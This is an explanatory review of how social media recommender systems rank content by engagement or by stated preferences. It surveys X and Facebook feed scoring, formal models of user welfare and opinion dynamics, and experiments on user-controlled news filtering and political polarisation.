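# Ranking by What People Do or by What They Say They Want: Effects of Recommender Systems on Public Opinion

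## How a feed learns what people want

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person, from far more than anyone could look through, and puts them in order. Social networks use these systems to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that appears when a user opens the app. Video sites, shops and many news sites use them too. Because so much political news and argument now reaches people this way, researchers want to know whether the choice and order of posts change what people believe and how they regard those who disagree with them.

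A revealed preference is what a platform infers a person wants from what they do, such as watching a video to the end. A stated preference is what a person says they want in a survey, a setting or an instruction. Large platforms rely mostly on revealed preferences. Engagement-based ranking orders content by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Stated-preference ranking orders content by what the user has said, or would probably say, they want to see.

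*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of ranking on the same users' feeds. Few other studies have done this. Most compare engagement-based ranking with a related alternative, often a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows without making any predictions.

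### From candidates to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of the machinery because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of its "For You" feed backwards, from the finished timeline to the data behind it. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has reacted to before. Filters drop anything older than 48 hours, duplicates, and posts the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, through fifteen kinds of engagement. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

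score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The system then adjusts the scores. By default, the code cuts the score of a stranger's post by a quarter. It cuts a stranger's reply by a further quarter, which leaves about 56% of the original score. After more filtering, the system inserts advertisements between the posts and shows the user the result.

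Facebook's feed works in much the same way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model cuts the candidate posts to about 500. Heavier models then predict reactions to them, and the system sorts the posts by a single relevance score, adjusting the order so that several videos do not appear in a row. The platforms differ in which reactions they predict and how much each one counts.

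The weights reflect the company's own priorities, and outsiders have rarely been able to see them. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer read, all thirty weights were zero because X set the live values elsewhere, so they could tell which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X published figures in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays them from Business Insider: about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

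JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walk through the same code, explains that these weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act. The formula doesn't count other people's past actions, so the weights do not mean that one reply outweighs ten likes. Some weights are large partly because the actions are rare. People like posts far more often than they reply to them, so a reply probability of one or two per cent needs a large multiplier to affect the order. The figures also date quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the code releases and a weaker source than the others, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by December 2026.

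### Signals between doing and saying

Viewing time is at the revealed end of the range. Everybody produces it without having to make a decision, but it is hard to interpret. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. A click involves a small decision, but people make it based on a headline, before they have seen the content. A like is deliberate and usually signals approval. A reply takes more effort than any of these, but people also reply to posts they dislike.

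A feed that ranks by engagement already uses a little stated preference, through the "not interested" button. Pressing it is an explicit statement about a post, but the platform handles it like any other reaction. The model predicts how likely the user is to press it, and the formula gives that probability a negative weight. On X, by Mick's count, the weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Negative feedback already had a high weight when Twitter first released its code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this but said more explicit controls would be better.

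Survey answers are closer to stated preferences, but they depend on how the question is worded. Meta describes Facebook asking users whether a post was "worth your time". For Reels, its short videos, Facebook asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. A user could easily answer those questions differently about the same celebrity quarrel. Value sliders let users choose to see more or less of a category, such as a topic, an abstract value or a degree of partisanship. Written instructions allow the most nuance. Trattner's example is a request to keep the local newspaper but show fewer disaster videos, which is simple to say but awkward to set in a menu. Some large platforms now accept such requests but weigh them alongside behaviour, so a user who asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches several gives the platform conflicting evidence.

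When people's behaviour conflicts with what they say they want, the case for trusting behaviour is that it takes time and effort. A person can tell a survey that they want foreign affairs and long investigations, then skip every one of them. The case against, which Milli and colleagues draw from earlier work in psychology and economics, is that lingering and impulsive tapping come from fast, intuitive thinking, so a system that learns from them may reproduce biases its users would reject on reflection. But they also caution that if an engagement-based feed contains more emotional posts than the accounts a user follows would supply on their own, the user may simply like emotional posts and have had no way to select them.

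People also don't always have preferences ready to state. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) prefer the term "reflective preferences", because what people want from a feed is often vague, changes over time, and takes shape only when something prompts them to think about it.

### What a follow says

Users who follow an account deliberately tell the platform whose posts they want to see, but not which ones. A user who follows a colleague for her recipes also gets her views on immigration.

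A chronological feed is built entirely from such statements, because the user has chosen every account in it. It uses no predictions. Milli and colleagues use it as a baseline to see what Twitter's ranking adds beyond the user's choice of whom to follow.

The comparison is an imperfect test of revealed against stated preference because switching to the chronological feed changes several things at once. It removes posts from strangers, favours accounts that post often, and puts the newest post first whether or not anyone would value it. Any of these changes could explain a difference in the two feeds' effects.

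### How a few answers become a prediction for everyone

Someone who scrolls past two hundred posts leaves two hundred viewing times but, on most days, no survey answer. Asking more often would make scrolling less pleasant. When Meta introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook, it said that likes and other interactions supplied billions of examples and the buttons far fewer (Meta, 2022). Barua and colleagues judge that in-feed surveys are typically too sparse, and the answers too general, to model one person's tastes. They add that people seldom use the controls platforms already provide.

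Platforms get round this with a second model. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Facebook puts its question to a random selection of Reels viewers, who answer on a five-point scale. Each answer becomes a training example that pairs the rating with the system's data on that viewer and that video. From many examples, the model learns which circumstances tend to go with a high rating. It can then estimate how any viewer would rate any video, even if that viewer has never answered a survey, and the ranking formula can use the estimate as one more term. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a similar proxy model, which adjusts scores in the last stage of a social media platform's ranking.

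The survey model's data about each viewer is largely behavioural. Meta (2026) calls its survey feedback "extremely sparse" and compensates by feeding its existing predictions of likes, viewing time and other reactions into the survey model. Suppose viewers often give low ratings to videos they watch to the end but would never share. The model will then predict lower ratings for similar videos for everyone. That may well be an improvement on using viewing time alone, but someone who has never answered a survey gets recommendations based on the stated tastes of people who behave similarly. If people who answer surveys differ from those who don't, the estimates will reflect that difference too.

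### An invented example

Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the same ratio as in X's August 2026 figures. It has three candidate posts to rank for one user. The probabilities in this example are invented, and so are the user's answers about whether they want to see each post.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Engagement score | Wants to see it? |
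|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about the other party | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.52 | No |
| Post praising the user's own side | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Local news explainer | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 | Yes |

The angry post gets (1 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.52. Engagement-based ranking therefore gives this order:

1. Angry post about the other party
2. Post praising the user's own side
3. Local news explainer

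Stated-preference ranking leaves out the post the user does not want. The other two have equal claims, so let the engagement score break the tie:

1. Post praising the user's own side
2. Local news explainer

The hostile post has gone, and the partisan one has moved to the top. The user didn't ask for opposing views in their answers, so none appear. Researchers call content that agrees with the reader's views pro-attitudinal and content that goes against them counter-attitudinal. A feed that follows what people say they want can become calmer but stay just as one-sided, or become more so.

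The engagement order also depends heavily on the weights. With any reply weight below 2, the same behaviour would put the post praising the user's own side first. A "not interested" term could also change the order. If its ratio to a like were about −79 to 1, as Mick gives for December, the angry post would drop below the news explainer once the predicted chance of the user pressing the button on it was just over half a per cent. This assumes no chance of the user pressing it on the other two posts. A study that finds harm from one engagement formula therefore does not show that every formula using behaviour is harmful.

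### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

Exposure is the content a person is shown, whether or not they react to it. Researchers record it with platform logs or browser extensions and then classify the posts. Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each participant's feeds and asked the participants to place the political ones on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). A tweet's partisanship was its distance from zero. Participants also judged whether the author expressed animosity towards their out-group, the opposing political side. As a check, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions. Exposure differs from selective exposure, the tendency to consume content that agrees with one's views. To measure that tendency, researchers need to know what people passed over as well as what they opened.

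Polarisation can mean that people's positions on issues move further apart. In research on feeds it more often means affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. If a new feed raises their rating of the other party to 27, the gap falls to 53. The gap would also fall to 53 if their rating of their own party dropped to 78 and the other stayed at 25, so the two ratings are worth reading separately. Milli and colleagues measured how readers felt about each side just after reading a given tweet, a reaction that may not last until the next day.

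Opinion covers what people think about policies, politicians and events. Researchers usually measure it by asking the same questions before and after a change of feed, or by comparing groups randomly assigned to different feeds. For example, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports a study of nearly 5,000 X users that compared political attitudes under the "For You" algorithm and the chronological feed. That design tests a whole ranking system rather than the source of its preference data. Opinion can shift without polarisation if everyone moves in the same direction.

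Studies use different scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. An effect of 0.2 SD means the average moved by a fifth of that spread.

The quality of public debate is the hardest of the four to measure. Some researchers count insults or threats, using human raters or automatic classifiers. Others look at how reliable the news in circulation is, whether people give reasons, or whether opponents answer each other's points. These are properties of a conversation, and an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers may not change the conversation, because the people writing the posts still write for the old ranking. Writers pay attention to how posts are ranked. Within days of X's August disclosure, Hutchinson was passing on advice about what to post. By December, according to Mick, X had begun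 checking posts for labels that mark them as fishing for replies, under a rule that the replies such posts are likely to get should not raise their ranking.

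## What formal models predict

A formal model reduces a platform to a few equations, so a reader can change one quantity and see what else changes. Its conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions behind the equations.

Two kinds of model are relevant to the choice between revealed and stated preferences. In the first, the user's tastes stay fixed, and the question is whether a platform can infer from behaviour what is good for the user. In the second, the feed changes the user's opinions, and the user's reactions then change the feed. Nearly all of these models describe systems that learn from behaviour. Any stated preferences they include supplement the behavioural data rather than replace it, so most conclusions about ranking by stated preferences have to be inferred.

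### One user, two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who takes the nearly empty bowl as proof of enjoyment will refill it either way. Like this host, the platform in their model aims to make users happy, but its only evidence is how long they stay.

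The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two systems decide what the user does. If an item appeals to the impulsive system 1, the user continues to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective system 2 decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when an item does not appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. The model does not prove this judgement about what counts as welfare.

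Four quantities describe the user's situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still has a use for the content.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still has a use for more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1 and carries the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

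A session has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough. Since that happens with probability 1 − q after each item, the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase system 2 has finished, but the user can leave only when an item fails to catch system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items bring system 2 nothing and cost W each in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

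expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, system 2 expects to lose by visiting, so the user stays away and the session length is zero.

With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the first phase lasts five items and is worth 2.5. If p = 0.5, the user sits through one unwanted item on average, so the session lasts six items and utility is 1.5. If p = 0.7, the session grows to about 7.3 items and utility drops to about 0.17. If p = 0.75, utility would be −0.5, so the user quits.

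If a platform tested steadily more moreish content, sessions would lengthen at every step and then collapse. Sessions are longest, at 7.5 items, when the content's moreishness, p, is about 0.71, which is exactly where the user's utility reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content that maximises session length leaves the user no better off than not visiting. The model therefore offers an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

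The platform could not tell from session length alone whether utility had risen or fallen. Suppose sessions grow from five items to six. If p has risen from 0 to 0.5, utility has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5, but if p is still 0 and q has risen from 0.8 to about 0.83, utility has risen from 2.5 to 3. An independent browser plug-in that reordered the feed in the user's interest would have the same difficulty if it had only the same behavioural data.

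### When longer sessions do mean happier users

Content that appeals to impulse is often also better. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this by letting v rise with p. The last column below adds 0.8p to each item's value, with 0.8 chosen here for illustration, and changes nothing else.

| p | Items per session, if the user comes | Utility with v fixed at 1.5 | Utility with v = 1.5 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|---|
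| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 | 2.97 |
| 0.75 | 8 | −0.5 (quits) | 2.5 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | −3.17 (quits) | 0.23 |

In the last column, engagement and welfare rise together until p reaches 0.5. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the user's welfare falls. A platform that correctly concluded from early tests that raising p helped users could therefore reduce their welfare by raising it further.

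A longer session can leave a user worse off even when impulse plays no part. A long series of instructional videos can keep someone watching for an hour when a short video would have answered the question. In the model, the long series has a higher q and a lower v. With p = 0, moving from q = 0.8 and v = 1.5 to q = 0.9 and v = 1.2 doubles the session from five items to ten but lowers utility from 2.5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the content with the longest sessions differs from the content with the highest utility, the more engaging content is more moreish, holds system 2's interest for longer at a lower value per item, or both.

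Conversely, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best possible session lasts five items, the user loses at most about 0.28 in utility, compared with a best possible utility of around 2.5.

In this model, stated preferences serve as a check on behaviour. A platform could ask users after each session how satisfied they were and compare the answers with session length. Among long sessions, satisfaction rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if q is less than p. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the first example above, users want five items and consume six, which implies that p is 0.5. A small survey could thus show where a platform can rely on behaviour, without users having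 to rate every post. Cutting regretted time to zero would be a poor target, though, because users who never visit also have no regretted time.

The model assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them and that every item comes from the same fixed mix. It leaves out how past use can build a habit. It also doesn't model politics, so applying it to divisive posts would require separate evidence that such posts are moreish and that their readers, on reflection, place little value on them.

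### Losses without an impulsive side

Behaviour can mislead a platform even when users always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items at a time, and the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and a great deal to a few, so they average zero across the population. If 1% of users love niche items, each niche item is worth 99 to them.

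The platform records only whether the user picked something, so an item worth 99 to the user counts the same as an item worth 1. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing two popular items every time, and the enthusiasts never find the niche items they would have loved. Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one popular item and one niche item, then returning to popular items once a user's choices suggest no taste for the niche. When enthusiasts are very rare, this trial lasts little more than one round for almost everyone else, so it reduces engagement very little. If a platform gives each future interaction 99% of the weight of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and average utility rises by 53.4%. If it counts only the present interaction, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%.

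The gain in utility depends heavily on the assumption that enthusiasts become proportionally more enthusiastic as they become rarer. The 53.4% average therefore combines an enormous gain for very few people with a slight loss for the rest. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that had no prior information about them. The pattern persisted when few people liked the niche content. The researchers did not model boredom, changing tastes or inner conflict.

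Their remedy is to give people a wider choice and learn more from their behaviour, which requires no stated preferences. Some of the harm that critics attribute to revealed preferences may therefore come from platforms offering too few options for people's choices to show what they prefer.

### Steering a feed against one's own impulses

Many users know that the feed learns from them, and may skip a tempting video to avoid getting more like it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much patience this takes. In his model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. The platform maximises total engagement, using each response to update its estimate of the user's type.

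One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs hold everyone's attention for longer, so by default the platform plays them. Refusing a song tells the platform something about this listener, but it also costs her the pleasure of that song. If people with her priorities make up enough of the audience, refusing now and then is sufficient. If other people's tastes dominate, she has to refuse every time, and doing so pays only if she looks far enough ahead:

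number of interactions she must look ahead > R/(R − r)

R is her reward from the calm music and r is her reward from the singer. If R = 1, the threshold is two interactions when r = 0.5, five when r = 0.8, and ten when r = 0.9. She has to look furthest ahead to steer the platform when the singer is nearly as rewarding as the calm music. A listener who looks less far ahead than the threshold accepts every tempting song, so her choices never lead the platform to change its recommendations.

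Shirali then adds a button that lets the user signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click. Suppose the singer's songs hold her for twice as long as the calm music, r is 0.8 and the effort of pressing the button is 0.1. The threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. She can also accept about half of the tempting songs, because she now shows the platform who she is partly by pressing the button.

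Of these models, this one comes closest to testing a stated signal, which it adds to behaviour. The platform still maximises engagement. The button helps because the listener also turns down enough songs to make them unprofitable. Shirali assumes that no user presses the button and then watches anyway, but platforms face this conflict when users ask for fewer disaster videos and still watch them. He also assumes that users know their own rewards and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. The outcome is the user's reward, and the model does not measure political exposure or opinion.

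### When the feed changes the opinion

The three models so far assume that using the app does not change the user's tastes. Models of opinion drop that assumption. An early one, by Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), concerns biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already believes. According to *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019), every book in the model leans one of two ways, and the mix of books a person owns represents their opinion. The recommender has no information about which way a book leans. It counts as polarising if its next suggestion would make the mix more uneven. Dandekar and colleagues analysed three common algorithms this way, one step at a time.

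Rossi and colleagues follow the loop for as long as it runs. Their user has an opinion between −1 and +1 on a single issue and receives one article at a time, which takes either the −1 or the +1 position. After each article:

new opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × position of the article

The three weights add up to 1. The chance of a click is ½ + ½ × (opinion × position), so a user at +0.3 clicks on 65% of the articles that agree with her and 35% of those that do not. The recommender shows the position with the higher click rate so far with probability 1 − ε, and the other position with probability ε.

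One simulation uses α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15, with an initial opinion of +0.3. If ε is 0.05, the recommender responds to this mild lean with content that is 95% one-sided, and the formula gives a long-run opinion of +0.6. If the first few clicks happen to favour the other position, the same user can settle at −0.3 instead.

Raising ε adds randomness and weakens the effect. These figures come from putting other values of ε into their formulas, for a user who settles on the positive side:

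| Share of articles from the favoured position | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 | 77% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 63.5% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% |

Going from 95% to 80% removes a third of the shift in opinion relative to a random feed, but half of the extra clicks. The random feed is not a neutral baseline in this model, because it draws a user who started at 0.3 halfway to the centre (bottom row).

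Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline influences the user whether or not she clicks, and that an opposing headline influences her as much as an agreeable one. Her bias affects only her clicks, so any one-sided drift in her opinion must come from the recommender. They leave out friends, other news sources and all other users.

The assumption about how opposing articles pull readers matters most for policy. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a person's tastes and an item's attributes as arrows, and measure affinity by how closely the arrows align, from −1 to +1. If a feed keeps showing someone the same kind of item, and each viewing has a moderate effect (a step size of 0.5 in their formula), five viewings raise an initial affinity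 of 0.2 to about 0.84 and lower one of −0.2 to about −0.84.

In Rossi's model, seeing more content that opposes their views moderates users' opinions, while in Dean and Morgenstern's it hardens them. Under the second assumption, polarisation does not require personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work in which giving a whole population the same content drives people to two opposite poles. The models cannot show which kind of user is more common, because that requires evidence on real attitudes from field experiments.

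Dean and Morgenstern also design a recommender with a different goal, which is to keep people's preferences where they started. It tries to do this by showing a mix of items whose effects on those preferences roughly cancel out. This works if the catalogue is varied enough and the system can learn each person's initial preferences. Learning them is awkward because every item the system shows for that purpose also changes the person's preferences a little.

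### Shifts that averages hide

A survey of a whole population might miss these movements. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) extends Rossi's model to a large population and to articles that can take any position on a continuous scale. The recommender repeats the article that has earned the best reaction so far and tries a new one at fixed intervals.

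The clearest case removes the later trials, so each person permanently receives one randomly chosen position. Suppose people's opinions and the available articles have the same bell-shaped distribution, and initial opinions have no lasting pull. Everyone then drifts to the position they received. Since those positions have the same distribution as the original opinions, polls taken before and after would look identical, even though the typical person has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations.

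This concealment is complete only in the extreme case. If initial opinions keep a third of the weight in the long run, as the settings in one of their illustrations imply, their formulas give a typical individual shift of 0.94 SD. The spread of opinion in the population then shrinks by about a quarter, which a good poll would detect. In Lanzetti and colleagues' simulations, the mismatch also fades as people hold more firmly to their starting views.

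The model assumes that all users are equally susceptible to influence and have no contact with anyone else. Still, it shows a weakness in the many studies that report only the average change in opinion. If a feed moves some people left and others right by similar amounts, these studies will find no effect.

### A popularity ranking, tested on people

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) also tests its model with human participants. In the model, users choose from a ranked list of news articles. Each click earns the article one point, and a like or share earns it a bonus. The articles with the most points go to the top, where the next user is more likely to click on them. A personalisation setting controls whether all users share one list or left, centre and right users each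 have a list that counts only their own group's clicks.

They first measured the behaviour assumed in the model. In May and June 2025, 432 US participants from an online panel saw articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each topic had ten articles about the same event in random order, two from each of five political positions. Participants had to open one, and then said whether they would like it or share it on social media. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. Centrists chose articles from their own position about twice as often as they would have by chance, and people at the extremes about one and a half times as often. People on the far left said they would like or share what they had read about 50% of the time, those on the far right about 47%, and everyone else 30 to 40%.

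This difference in activity gives people at the extremes more influence over the list. The strongest version of the ranking adds 100 points for a like or share to the 1 point for a click. Visitors from the far left like or share 50% of the time, so their average click is worth 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points. That is about 40% more than the 36 points for a typical moderate, whose rate is 35%.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed after every visit. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a shared list that counted only clicks with personalised lists that also gave the 100-point bonus. They ran each version three times per topic, with about 253 visits per run, and analysed the last 200 clicks.

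Under the personalised lists with the bonus, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and clicks on centrist articles fell by about 15 to 20%. Centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 out of 10 on the shared list and 5.5 on the list for right-leaning users, while far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. The articles people chose became more extreme on all four topics, although the difference for climate change was not statistically significant. The gap between the articles left- and right-leaning participants chose widened on every topic except gender.

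The experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Only the simulations tested them separately, and in those, personalisation drove the two sides apart more than the bonus did. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks, not attitudes. Their participants chose one article from a short list with political labels, which is very different from scrolling through a feed.

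The experiment also did not compare revealed with stated preferences. Both rankings learned from clicks, and neither used what people said they wanted to see. Participants did state which posts they would like or share, but the experiment used those answers as a proxy for behaviour.

Simulations by Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, match one part of this result. Their users can like, dislike or ignore an item and vary how long they watch it, and the recommender uses all of these responses to choose what to show next. Giving weight to what is popular across the whole population reduced polarisation, much as the shared list did for D'Ignazi's participants. Offering neutral content also reduced polarisation if the feed drew on a small number of positions.

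### If a stated signal replaces the click

Instead of counting clicks, a platform could ask people whether they want to see more articles like a given one. None of the models above includes this change, so what follows is inferred from their equations.

Rossi's formula for long-run opinion includes the user's initial opinion, the weights and ε, but not the click probabilities. The recommender's choice depends only on which position is ahead, so a stated signal that favours agreement by 55 to 45 produces the same result as clicks that favour it by 65 to 35. In both cases, exposure is 95% one-sided and the user ends up at +0.6. The other models have similar implications. Lanzetti and colleagues' analysis holds for any reaction that weakens as an article gets further from the user's opinion, which would include a satisfaction rating. Dean and Morgenstern treat ratings and viewing time as interchangeable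 measures of affinity. If people ask for what they agree with, ranking by stated preferences does not break the feedback loop between opinion and exposure. It could even narrow exposure further by removing opposing posts that an engagement-based feed shows because they draw annoyed replies.

The outcome changes if people make statements about the mix instead of about single items. A user who asks for equal numbers of articles from both sides in effect sets ε to 0.5, as in the bottom row of the table above. But a platform can also avoid the drift using only clicks. If it showed the two positions in proportion to their current click rates, the user at +0.3 would get 65% of her articles from her side and 35% from the other. The average position of those articles is +0.3, so under Rossi's equations her opinion would not move. How a platform turns preferences into a ranking can therefore matter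 as much as where the preferences come from.

The effect of a ranking signal also depends on which users supply it. In the popularity model, part of the extremism arises because people at the extremes are more willing to like and share. Surveying randomly chosen users, as Facebook does for Reels, should reduce their extra influence, provided that moderates answer as often as everyone else. A "show more" button that people press only when they feel strongly could restore it. With either signal, personalised lists would still separate left from right as long as each side asked for its own news.

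## Experiments on news sites where readers or the system choose the filter

In the models, readers who ask for agreeable articles drift in much the same way as readers who click on them, but readers who ask for a balanced mix do not drift. To find out what people ask for in practice, researchers have built their own news sites and apps. They let some readers set the filter, use software to filter the news for others, and record what each group reads.

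### Who filters, and from what data

These experiments can look like tests of stated against revealed preferences, but most of them test something else. On any personalised news site, either the reader or the system sets the filter. Separately, the filter works either from what the reader has said or from what the reader has done. All four combinations are possible:

| | Filter uses statements | Filter uses behaviour |
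|---|---|---|
| **Reader sets it** | A slider, or a list of chosen topics | A reader switches on "recommended from your history" |
| **System sets it** | Software matches articles to a questionnaire | Engagement-based ranking |

A test of stated against revealed preferences has to vary which kind of preference the ranking uses while keeping the same party in control of the filter. An experiment that gives one group of readers sliders and lets software choose for another varies who controls the filter, and may leave the kind of preference unchanged.

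*How Technology Encourages Political Selective Exposure*, a theoretical paper, distinguishes user-driven customisability, where readers choose the filter, from system-driven customisability, where the system chooses it. It also distinguishes filtering by topic from filtering by ideology. A reader who picks "immigration" may get articles from both sides, but one who picks "conservative" has asked for only one side. Two sites could therefore give readers equal control and still have opposite effects on what they see.

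### Reader control and exposure to opposing views

In *Automating the News*, Beam (2014) ran an online mock election in which adult internet users in Ohio followed the campaign through news portals. The portals differed in whether recommendations were computer-generated or based on the reader's own customisation, and in whether they showed the full range of news or only the recommended headlines. Personalised portals increased selective exposure, but those based on readers' explicit choices led to significantly more exposure to views contrary to their own.

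In Washington State University's account of the work, the lesson for designers was to let readers control their news preferences instead of automating the choice. The account also covers a national survey, analysed in *Personalized News Portals* (Beam and Kosicki, 2014), in which users of personalised news reported seeing more categories and sources of news than other readers. The survey is weaker evidence, since people who already follow the news closely may be more likely to set up a portal.

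Three years later, a second experiment seemed to find the opposite. University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017) describes how Ivan Dylko, Igor Dolgov and their colleagues surveyed participants about their political attitudes. A month later, they randomly assigned each participant to one of four political websites carrying liberal and conservative articles. Readers could customise one site themselves. The researchers tailored another to each reader's politics, a third combined both kinds of filtering, and the fourth was the same for everyone. The team logged clicks and reading time. Either kind of customisation led people to read more that matched their views and less that opposed them, and the effect was strongest among political moderates. People with extreme views already read so little from the other side that a filter could not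 remove much more.

The same team's later paper, Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization*, adds that user control weakened the link between the system's filtering and selective exposure. That sounds like good news for user control, but it need not be. In the invented figures below, each cell is the share of a person's reading that agrees with their views:

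| | No system filter | System filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader cannot customise** | 50% | 70% |
| **Reader can customise** | 60% | 72% |

User control weakens the effect of the system's filter, which adds 20 percentage points when readers have no control and only 12 when they do. Yet readers with both kinds of filtering have the most one-sided diet of all, because their own choices had already narrowed what they read. If their figure (bottom right) were 62% instead, their diet would be less one-sided than that of readers with the system's filter alone (70%). The system's filter would have a weaker effect under user control in both cases, so a weaker effect doesn't show which group has the more one-sided diet.

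The same table shows how Beam and Dylko could both be right. Beam's finding in favour of control is about which kind of personalisation exposes readers to more opposing news, and in the table readers who customise (60%) do better than readers whose news the system filters (70%). Dylko's comparison includes a site with no personalisation, and readers who customise do worse than readers of that site (50%).

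### From exposure to knowledge and attitudes

Beam also measured what readers learned. In *Automating the News*, personalisation affects knowledge by two paths that pull in opposite directions. The indirect path runs through elaboration, meaning how much readers think about the news and connect it with what they already know. The direct path is whatever effect remains once elaboration is accounted for:

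total effect = direct effect + (effect on elaboration × effect of elaboration on knowledge)

Beam found that using a personalised news system had a negative direct effect on knowledge. He also found a positive indirect effect through elaboration, but only on portals that hid everything except the recommended headlines. As a hypothetical example, suppose such a portal raises elaboration by 0.4 points, and each point is worth half a correct answer on a quiz. The indirect effect is then +0.2 answers, but if the direct effect is −0.5, readers still get 0.3 fewer answers right overall. Readers with a shorter list may think harder about each article and still miss facts that only the hidden articles contained.

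Dylko and colleagues describe a similar path from customisation to attitudes. Customisation led people to read more articles they agreed with, and this selective exposure accounted statistically for the link between customisation and more polarised attitudes. In both studies, the evidence that the site changed people's thinking or reading is stronger than the evidence that this change then affected their attitudes. The researchers assigned people to sites at random, but they did not assign anyone to think harder or to read more agreeable articles. People whose views were already hardening may have chosen more one-sided reading, which would produce the same statistical pattern.

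These experiments were early attempts. In Newswise's *Research shows technology may help speed political polarization*, Dolgov described his team as one of only two to have tested the mechanism experimentally. The experiments show that control over the filter can matter on small, purpose-built sites, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect is on a modern feed.

### Automatic filters that learned nothing from clicks

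Dylko describes system-driven filtering outside the laboratory as following people's browsing patterns. In his experiment, however, the system's filter used survey answers that participants had given a month earlier. Both kinds of site therefore used stated preferences, and they differed in whether the reader or the researchers applied the filter. The experiment did not test whether clicks are a worse guide than statements.

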